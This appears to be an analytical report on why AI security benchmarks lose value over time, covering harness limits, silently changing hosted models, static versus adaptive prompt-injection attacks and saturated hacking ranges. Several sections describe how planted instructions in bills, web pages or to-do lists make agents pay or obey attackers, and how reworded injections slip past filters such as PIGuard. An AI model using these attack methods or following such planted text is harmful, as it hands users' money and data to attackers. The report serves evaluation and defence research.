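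In May 2026 this limit appeared harmless, because failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left and did not cluster at 300. By September it was affecting results. Sol's score on OpenAI's newer V8 flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5% with looser limits. Astra's score of 39.0% is about seven times Sol's lower score but only 3.4 times its higher one. The comparison may still favor either model, because OpenAI doesn't report what Astra would score with looser limits.

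The amount of work in a turn can also vary. Lee and Brumley define a turn as one round of thinking plus one tool call, but their instructions encourage models to make several calls in a single response. If such a response counts as one turn, a model that has learned to bundle its calls gets more done in 300 turns than an older model that makes one call at a time.

CyberGym's main runs allowed 100 rounds. Agents succeeded more often in the early steps and failed more often near the limit. The limit may have cut off promising work, or the tasks still unsolved by then may have been the hard ones. The amount of reasoning within each round made a larger difference. With the same 100 rounds, GPT-5 scored 7.7% at minimal reasoning effort and 22.0% at high effort, though Wang and colleagues also allowed more output tokens at high effort. A token limit chosen for models that reason briefly would hide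 most of that gain. The AI Security Institute's cap on tokens in its cyber ranges could have a similar effect.

When a run is limited in dollars, a change in prices changes how much work the agent can do. Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to the developers' services, instead of through an intermediary, halved the cost of a run because the services could reuse text they had already processed. Scores stayed the same because the runs were limited by turns. With a fixed budget in dollars, each agent could have done about twice as much work through the direct connection.

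Removing a benchmark's time limit doesn't always change the results much. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on ExploitGym without its six-hour limit and reports that both models were fast enough for this to have little effect.

### Models that change behind the same name

Many models run only on their developers' servers. The tester sends text through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and cannot inspect what produces the reply. The developer can replace the model, change its default settings or add a safety filter without changing the model's name.

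OpenAI ran ExploitBench on Astra without the safeguards that apply to customers. The released version refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, so a customer who repeated the test at launch would probably have recorded mostly refusals. OpenAI also planned to loosen the safeguards for some defenders within weeks, which could have raised their scores without any improvement in the model. Similarly, the ExploitGym scores that OpenAI lists for Claude Fable come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards, so customers who use Fable can't expect the same results.

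OpenAI reports each model's highest score across several levels of reasoning effort, so a customer who uses the default level may get worse results. The harness can also change without the user changing anything. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work when a long session exceeds its memory, and planned to make it the default within weeks. Two runs of "Astra in Codex" a month apart could therefore differ in how much the agent remembers.

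Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A user could delete the marks in seconds, but an automatic grader that ran the answers unedited counted them as failures. They could make this comparison because OpenAI offered both versions under dated names.

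A hosted model with a dated name can still perform differently between runs because of server faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes errors that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one error sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. A benchmark run during that hour could have underestimated the model.

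### Running old and new models side by side

The best protection is to test the models in question at the same time, with the same images, harness version and limits, instead of comparing a new score with an old published one. It also helps to rerun the old model. Let O₁ be the old model's original score, O₂ its score today, and N₂ the new model's score today. Then

N₂ − O₁ = (N₂ − O₂) + (O₂ − O₁)

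The gap between a new model's score and an old model's published score is the difference between the two models in today's set-up plus the change in the old model's score since its original test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model scored 20% in 2025 and scores 28% now, while the new model scores 45%. The published scores suggest a gain of 25 points, but 8 of those come from changes in the set-up or from chance, and the new model's lead is 17 points. That lead may be specific to today's harness, since a harness can help one model and hurt another.

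A single run of each model isn't enough. Conde and colleagues recommend repeated runs and two statistics for comparing them. Welch's t-test indicates whether chance could easily explain the difference between two averages. Its statistic is

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x̄ is a model's average score, s the standard deviation of its scores and n the number of runs. Cohen's d divides the same difference by the typical spread between runs, which shows how large the difference is. If one model scores 23, 27 and 31 in three runs and another scores 18, 22 and 26, the averages differ by 5 points and both standard deviations are 4. Then t is about 1.5, with a p-value of about 0.2, and d is 1.25. By the usual conventions the difference is large but not statistically significant, so the tester needs more runs before concluding that the models are equal or that one is better.

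Developers eventually retire old hosted models, and then outsiders can't rerun them. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, is a more durable reference, as long as the tester also keeps the software that runs it.

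## Prompt-injection tests built on fixed attacks

In a prompt-injection test, the agent is the target, whereas in the benchmarks discussed so far it attacks or repairs software. The attack is an instruction planted in something the agent reads. Such attacks work because a language model receives the user's request and the outside material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions.

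The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A lower rate is better, but an agent that does nothing scores 0%. Testers therefore also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and utility under attack, the share it completes despite a planted instruction.

### How AgentDojo works

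AgentDojo has been the standard suite since 2024. Each of its four settings holds simulated data, such as an inbox or a bank account, and tools for reading and changing that data. In the banking setting, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill. The file with the bill has a placeholder, which the tester fills with an instruction to send money to the attacker. After the run, a program checks the account to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got any money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided an AI judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

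The first version of AgentDojo has 629 tests but only 27 attacker goals, so many tests repeat the same goal with a different user task. AgentDojo keeps the attacker's goal separate from the wording of the attack, so anyone can add new wordings. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that they did not mean it to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks. But researchers who test a new defence often use the wording that comes with the suite, an instruction to do the attacker's task before the user's.

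### How a published attack loses its force

Once an attack's wording is public, developers can train filters to recognise it and models to ignore it. This is legitimate and protects users against anyone who copies the published text. But an attacker can reword the attack, so the attack success rate on the test may fall much more than the real risk does.

Suppose a share p of real attacks resemble the published ones. If F is the success rate of those attacks and A the success rate of the others, the real rate is

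R = p·F + (1 − p)·A

Suppose, for example, that 40% of real attacks use the benchmark's fixed wording (p = 0.4), the rest are reworded, and both kinds succeed half the time at first. Training then reduces the success rate of the fixed attacks (F) to zero but leaves that of the reworded attacks (A) at 50%. The success rate on the benchmark falls from 50% to 0%, while the real rate falls only to 30%. If an attacker always rewords, p is zero and the training doesn't reduce the real rate at all.

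A fixed attack can also become less effective even if models aren't trained to resist it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an attack that addressed GPT-4o as "Claude" succeeded in 23.7% of tests, compared with 45.8% for one that named no model. A stored message that names last year's model could likewise work less well on a newer one.

Exposure to the attacks in a prompt-injection test makes an agent look safer than it is. This is usually worse for users than the error in a test of hacking ability, where exposure to the answers makes an agent look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. A developer who overestimates an agent's resistance to prompt injection may give it access to a bank account, whereas one who overestimates its hacking ability may add unnecessary safeguards.

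### Static and adaptive attacks on the same defences

Two studies from June 2026 tested defences with both static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the CheckerBench team) compared seven defences in AgentDojo. Two add reminders or markers around outside text, two filter it, two use a hidden check to detect interference, and one trains the model to ignore instructions in outside text.

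The static attacks were AgentDojo's own, run on 420 tests. The adaptive attacks were six automated procedures that revise the injection based on the defended agent's responses. For each defence, the researchers used the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across defences, and adaptive attacks 41.8%. The gap was 20.1 points, compared with 11.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against some defences that had low success rates for static attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign.

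These averages come from different sets of tests. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 tests, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If attacks of any kind succeed twice as often on those 40 as on the full set, the choice of tests alone could explain the average gap on Qwen3-4B.

It's much less likely to explain the results for the strongest defences. Suppose a defence lets through 8 of the 420 static attacks, or about 2%. Even if all 8 were among the 40 vulnerable tests, its static rate on those tests would be only 20%, well below 50%. With 40 tests, the 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, but these defences are clearly less effective than their static rates suggested.

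He and colleagues think the defences fail because they check whether a text resembles a known injection. An attacker can avoid the features these defences look for by phrasing the same demand as ordinary information. Their defence, RETA, trains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. The six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA in 2.92% of cases on one model and 3.75% on the other. Adaptive attacks therefore don't defeat every defence, although a later attacker may find methods that these six don't use.

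### AutoDojo's generated attacks

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that generates new injections for each combination of agent and defence. It covers three suites from AgentDojo (banking, Slack and travel) and three from the newer AgentDyn benchmark (coding on GitHub, shopping and everyday errands).

AutoDojo starts from existing attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed. It gives the ranking to a language model, which generates possible reasons why some attempts worked and others failed, then writes a new injection. AutoDojo plants this injection in a document that several user tasks require the agent to read, counts the successes and adds the result to the ranking. After six rounds, it keeps the best new injection. The only feedback the attacking model receives is the number of successes, and it has no access to the defence or the agent's reasoning.

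The researchers tested ten defences on five models. The table shows four defences for GPT-4o-mini on the 389 AgentDojo tests.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | a classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | a classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | a language model removes planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
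| DRIFT | the agent must keep to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of AutoDojo's attacks got through. The increase was smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where attack success rose from 0.0% to 4.6%. In one test, PIGuard deleted the fixed attack from a bill but let through a version that read like a routine billing notice, and the agent paid the attacker. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, which reduced benign utility by a quarter to a half on every model.

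Defences that restrict the agent's actions held up better than filters. CaMeL and ROPE track where information comes from and can block a payment to an account number taken from an untrusted document, however the attacker words the injection. Both depend on well-written security rules. On four of the five models, CaMeL reduced benign utility, the agent's task performance when not under attack, more than any other defence. ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points on AgentDojo, but some of the AutoDojo researchers also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

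Fixed attacks can also make a defence look effective when the model already resists them without it. The fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so the attack success rate would still be near zero after adding a defence that did nothing.

### Why vague requests leave agents more exposed

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the agent has to find out from outside material. The table shows AutoDojo's success rates against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard. The middle rate is calculated from the other two and the overall rate of 28.0%.

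| What the request leaves open | Example | Tests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | change my address to the one I give here | 127 | 17.3% |
| A detail, such as the amount or payee | pay the bill in this file | 238 | about 31% |
| The action itself | do everything on my to-do list | 24 | 54.2% |

If the user asks the agent to do everything on a list, the attacker only has to add an item. The injection can look like ordinary data, which a filter is unlikely to remove.

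The 24 tests in the last row come from only four user tasks, so 54.2% is a rough figure. AgentDyn has 12 such tasks. Its GitHub and shopping suites show the same pattern, but its errands suite does not. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents handling errands follow similar steps whatever the request, so they encounter planted text about equally often.

An overall attack success rate therefore depends on the mix of requests. Only 6% of these AgentDojo tests let the agent choose the action. If the three kinds of request were equally common, the overall rate for PIGuard would rise from 28% to about 34%, and users who delegate even more would be more exposed.

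### Did the attacks age, or were they always weak?

Adaptive attacks may succeed more often than fixed ones because models and filters have learned the fixed attacks. But the fixed attacks may also have been weak when they were new, in which case the test was poor from the start rather than out of date.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the fixed attacks and an equally persistent adaptive attacker against both old and new systems. The invented numbers below show the results to expect under each explanation and under a third possibility, that the systems have really become safer.

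| | Old system: fixed / adaptive | New system: fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks were always weak | 10% / 60% | 10% / 60% |
| The attacks aged | 55% / 60% | 5% / 60% |
| Protection improved | 55% / 60% | 5% / 10% |

Researchers could also keep some of the original attacks secret. New models that resisted the published attacks but not similar secret ones would probably have learned the published wording.

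No study has run the full comparison, but each explanation has partial support. AgentDojo's fixed attack was strong against older models without defences. Weighted by the number of tests, Ma and colleagues' results imply that it succeeded about 59% of the time on undefended GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, compared with 52.4% for AutoDojo's new injections. The fixed attack almost never works on Haiku 4.5, released in 2025.

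Adaptive attacks still work against Haiku 4.5, however. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted injections to seven agents that read web pages. Against Haiku 4.5, the original injections succeeded on 0.59% of tasks and the adapted ones on 78.81%. The settings and attackers differ from AutoDojo's, but the gap between original and adapted attacks is small on an old model and large on a newer one, as it would be if the original attacks had gone out of date.

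But *BrowseSafe++* also shows that even a new attack can be weak if it wasn't written for a particular agent. Most of its injections come from real websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections unchanged, the injections succeeded on only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. With up to 64 attempts and feedback after each failure, the rates rose to between 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 95.41% for Kimi K2.

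Filters may not need training on AgentDojo's attacks to stop them. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed a language model between the agent and its tools and told it to remove suspicious instructions. Without special training, this filter cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 57.69% to zero. They blame weak attacks, along with bugs and poor metrics in several benchmarks. The filter's model may have seen similar attacks in its training data, but the result suggests that the fixed attacks were easy to spot from the start.

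Within months of AgentDojo's release, its attacks were also far from the strongest possible. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The best old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. CAISI didn't report how well the new attacks worked on the previous version, so it's unclear whether the old attacks had become outdated in four months or had never been close to the best.

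On balance, the fixed attacks seem to have aged against models, while for filters they were probably too easy all along.

### The same attacks on successive models

The best evidence of change over time comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected 2,679 attacks that had each worked against at least one of 13 models and reran them unchanged. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

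The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was in the competition, and some of the attacks were chosen because they had beaten it. But Dziemian and colleagues took at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 were chosen this way. Even if all 369 worked again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro about 36% of the time, still more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's overall rate. The researchers also kept most of the attack texts private and don't name Google among the labs they worked with. Gemini 3 Pro's improvement therefore probably reflects better general resistance rather than memorization of these texts.

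Claude models show a similar trend. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though a true rate of 2% could produce that result.

Models have improved more against some attacks than others. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that write compliance documents. Attacks that try to override the model's instructions, the most familiar kind, succeeded 30% of the time on GPT-4o and never on Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks that falsify the document's contents succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-4o and 45% on Claude Sonnet 5. The two models come from different companies, so this isn't a clean comparison over time, but it shows how a test made up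 only of familiar attacks could make the problem look solved.

Other results don't fit a steady decline. *INFUSE* (2026) concludes that newer or more capable models aren't consistently more robust. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on GPT-5-Nano. The rate did fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, however, and a small model like Nano may sometimes try to carry out the attacker's task and fail. Debenedetti and colleagues made the same point in 2024, when more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

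Old attacks can also keep working. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found that several attack templates public since at least 2023 were still among the 20 most effective. Those 20 succeeded in 5% to 15% of runs. Publishing an attack therefore doesn't guarantee that developers will train against it, or that the training will work.

### What fixed attacks are still good for

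Static tests need far fewer runs than adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues needed 1,024 runs per agent to replay the original injections, but adapting them could take up to 65,536. A developer can run a static suite on every new version of an agent and quickly see whether an update has brought back a vulnerability that had been fixed.

Fixed attacks are also repeatable and test every system in the same way. An adaptive attacker may succeed against one agent and fail against another by luck, and an attack tuned on one model puts that model at a disadvantage. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether models can be manipulated into giving harmful answers, therefore excludes any model that helped create or tune its attacks.

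A high attack success rate on a static test is strong evidence that an agent is unsafe, since even an attacker who copies old text can control it. A low rate shows only that those particular attacks fail, so a company could use a static suite to reject bad agents and save adaptive testing for those that pass.

A fixed test suite would probably stay useful for longer if it were built from attacks that worked on the most resistant model available. In the Gray Swan competition, the 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the least resistant, never worked on Opus 4.5.

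### Developers who keep changing the attacks

Several AI companies now test with attacks that adapt. Perplexity, which makes a browser agent, built *BrowseSafe++* with university researchers and recorded the date on which each injection appeared. Perplexity released the adaptive attacker alongside the fixed set in case future defences stop the original injections. Anthropic has tested models with campaigns of 200 attempts in which an attacking model learns from its failures, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*. In an early 2026 system card, Anthropic listed results against adaptive attackers separately from those on an outside benchmark.

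A score from an adaptive attack means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in 100 would almost always succeed, so some of the tests must be much harder to break than others.

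A long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses an email agent running Opus 4.6 that withstood about 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets. Willison thinks the labs' training has made such attacks much harder but still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. Attackers choose their messages deliberately, so 6,000 failures are weak evidence of what a more skilled attacker would achieve.

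In Gray Swan's competition, the largest of these efforts, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. The paper's co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK government institutes. Dziemian and colleagues argue that static benchmarks quickly become obsolete, and they plan to update theirs every quarter with new competitions. They give each partner lab the attacks on its own models, which helps the lab fix weaknesses but also lets it train on part of the test. The next versions of those models may then do better on the old attacks than on new ones, so the organisers will need the new competitions to measure how much safer the models have become.

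## Tests that have become too easy to tell models apart

A benchmark can become saturated, or too easy to tell models apart, even if no model has seen its answers, the security flaws it covers are current, and its software still runs.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score models seem able to reach. If the scores are that close together but well below that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may separate models again when a new kind of model arrives.

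To measure saturation, they compare the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with its standard error SE:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap between the top models' scores. For example, if the top five models' scores on a 40-task benchmark ranged from 96% to 100%, the index would be 0.77. If they ranged from 60% to 100%, it would be about 0.015.

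Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks, with higher rates among older ones. That count depends heavily on their decision to treat a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n, which keeps a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. When they used the full number of tasks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little.

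### Why small differences near 100% are hard to measure

Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one. To detect this four times out of five, a tester who gives each model a separate random sample needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

tasks per model, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. If the failure rate falls from 40% to 20%, n is about 80. If it falls from 4% to 2%, n is about 1,100, because the gap between the scores shrinks much faster than the random variation. Giving both models the same tasks helps, but the second comparison would still take about 400 tasks in the best case, where the old model solves nothing that the new one misses.

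Cybench, the set of puzzles from hacking competitions, has only 40 tasks. Anthropic runs 35 of them, and in April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every one in all ten attempts. A model that fails one in 50 challenges like these would still get a perfect score on a set of 35 about half the time (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). The repeated attempts show that Mythos Preview is reliable on these 35 challenges, but they add little information about how it would do on others.

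Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 100% on Cybench, so it could not separate them. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the strongest models and began to consider whether to keep reporting results on such puzzles. Published solutions may have helped the models, as the audits of models looking up answers suggest, but Cybench can't rank models with perfect scores, whatever the reason.

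A large number of attempts can also hide how few distinct tasks a test has. In another of Anthropic's tests, models try to exploit bugs in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. They get five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, or 250 in total. But almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever group the model started from, so the 250 attempts were more like repeated runs of two tasks. Anthropic then ran a version without those bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

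Scores on some benchmarks level off below 100% because part of the test is faulty. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treated 95% as the maximum, but it suspects the true maximum is lower. The best models crash the program in at least 95% of tasks if any crash counts, and the instructions don't make it clear that only crashes caused by the described flaw count. Much of the gap between 83% and 100% may reflect these unclear instructions rather than a lack of skill.

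### AISI's time horizons

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has documented in detail how its tests reached their limits. Besides its cyber ranges, it has a suite of narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses this suite to estimate each model's time horizon at 80% reliability. This is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

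Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, and the usual way to describe the fall is a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here p(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, a sets the overall level, and b sets how steeply success declines. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

log₂ t₈₀ = (a − 1.39)/b

If t is in hours and a model has a = 3 and b = 1, its horizon is about 3 hours. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes.

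The method needs failures. If a model solves everything, its success rate doesn't fall with length, so b can't be estimated and any sufficiently long horizon fits the data. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. By May 2026 Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

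Six tasks are also too few to establish an 80% success rate at that length. A model that could reliably solve 80% of all such tasks would have about a one in four chance of solving all six in a random sample (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A model that could solve only 61% would still have about a one in 20 chance. The shorter tasks add some evidence, but not about how quickly success declines beyond 12 hours.

### What the token cap costs

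AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens because without it, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons. The limit makes models fail some tasks, and applying it to every model makes the results comparable over time. But it also changes what the horizon measures. A model may fail because it can't solve the task or because it needs 3 million tokens to do so, and an attacker could pay for the extra tokens.

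The cap doesn't affect all models equally. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) doubled one model's budget on Cybench from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens and found almost no improvement. The model had hit the lower limit in only 19% of its failures. In AISI's cyber ranges, by contrast, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and recent models gained the most from larger budgets. Horizons measured under the cap therefore probably understate how fast attackers with large budgets are gaining ability.

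The horizons still rose quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that they doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The February estimate is based on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out.

A doubling time gives a rough forecast of how long a test suite will last. If the longest task has length L, today's horizon is h and the doubling time is D, the horizon reaches the longest task after

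T = D × log₂(L/h)

Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours takes 5.5 doublings, or about 26 months at 4.7 months each, but AISI's suite was at its limit within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. Part of the difference may be that other models were already ahead of Sonnet 4.5, but progress was also faster than the trend. By the same formula, doubling the length of the longest task extends the suite's life by only one doubling time. To gain about five months, AISI would have to write a set of 24-hour tasks and ideally time experts on them.

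### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges contain longer attacks than the narrow suite. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

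The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. By May, AISI had tested a later version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

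A first completion doesn't mean that a range is saturated. With three or six successes out of ten, there is still room for a better model to score 10. But ten attempts can't reliably separate a 30% success rate from a 60% one. The average number of completed steps is more informative because it gives credit for partial progress. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they couldn't separate the strongest models, and it started building harder ones.

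### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December 2026, is the hardest of the new ranges. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with Windows machines on three separately administered networks for corporate, management and research work. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that blocks malicious programs, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route that its builders planted for the models to find.

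The agent starts on a machine with hacking tools but no login for the company's network. It has to obtain the password hash of the research network's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | none | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
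| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The success rates don't separate the two Astra models, but the times and costs do, since GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much. Measuring time and cost can therefore keep a saturated test useful for a while, though both also depend on the harness, the speed of the service and the price of tokens.

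The conditions made the attack easier than it would be against many well-defended companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody watched the network or responded to alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. The software also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

A configuration error in the range's router also let the agent disguise its connections as traffic from inside the network. It could then reach protected services without first breaking into the computers that face the outside, so the successful runs don't show that the models could have completed the whole attack AISI had designed. With the router fixed, Zero Energy might separate the two Astra models after all. But better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results, and Zorz reports that AISI acknowledged this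 too.

### Five months to build

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the strongest models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

If horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow roughly twofold in the time it takes to build a range like this. A range designed to be slightly too hard for the best current model may therefore be too easy by the time it opens. Builders have to design for the models that will exist half a year later, but if they make the range too hard, every model fails and the range can't separate them either. The doubling time comes from short tasks under a token cap, so it is only a rough guide for ranges.

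Zero Energy was still worth building. It revealed a large difference between Sol and the two Astra models, which would not have appeared on a range that none of them could solve. It can also be reused, for example with human defenders or an automated response to alerts. But it was useful for ranking the strongest models by success rate in only one round of tests.

### Keeping harder tasks in reserve

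Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, covers a wide range of difficulty with one benchmark. Its FrontierCyber has 226 challenges in four tiers, based on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws and sets only a goal, such as running code on the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
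|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The total rose from 15% to 38%, far more than chance could explain, and 38% leaves plenty of room for improvement. The differences are much smaller on Irregular's older Atomic suite of 22 challenges. Sol had already scored 94% on simulated network attacks, so Astra could gain at most six points, and it scored 100%. On evasion (avoiding detection), the models scored 51% and 52%. This looks like what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, because the scores are close together but far from the maximum.

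The tiers reflect predicted difficulty, which doesn't always match how models perform. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's results on Easy, Medium and Hard are almost identical. The Elite tier may therefore stay difficult for years or become too easy with the next model.

Because nobody planted the flaws, some Elite challenges may have no feasible solution, in which case the highest possible score is below 226. A tier that no current model solves can't show differences between those models, and neither can one that they all solve. The unsolved tier would become useful if stronger models began to solve part of it.

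### Release decisions and government tests

AI developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs and who may use it. A saturated test can still trigger a rule such as "add safeguards if the model can do this". But every later model triggers the same rule, so developers can't tell from the test whether a newer model needs stricter measures than the last one. Anthropic had Mythos Preview search for new flaws in real software, partly because the model had saturated nearly all of the company's tests. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model, citing its improved hacking ability as the reason.

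OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" category for hacking ability, which requires additional safeguards before release, according to SecurityWeek. Besides the model's perfect ExploitBench score, the published evidence included newly discovered flaws and an escape from a browser's protective sandbox. Constantin reports that AISI considered the model's Zero Energy results consistent with the rating.

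Equal scores near the maximum can also mislead people about relative risk, as they did in the dispute over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer ones that were not saturated, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Some of the similar scores came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, which added to the confusion.

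Governments have the same difficulty. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring models' abilities. It also quoted David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said the company had found public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. His claim is hard to reconcile with that year's published CyberGym results, in which GPT-5 reached 22%. Armadin's agents had additional training and human expertise, which may explain the difference, but the company also sells security tests and so has an interest in dismissing public ones.

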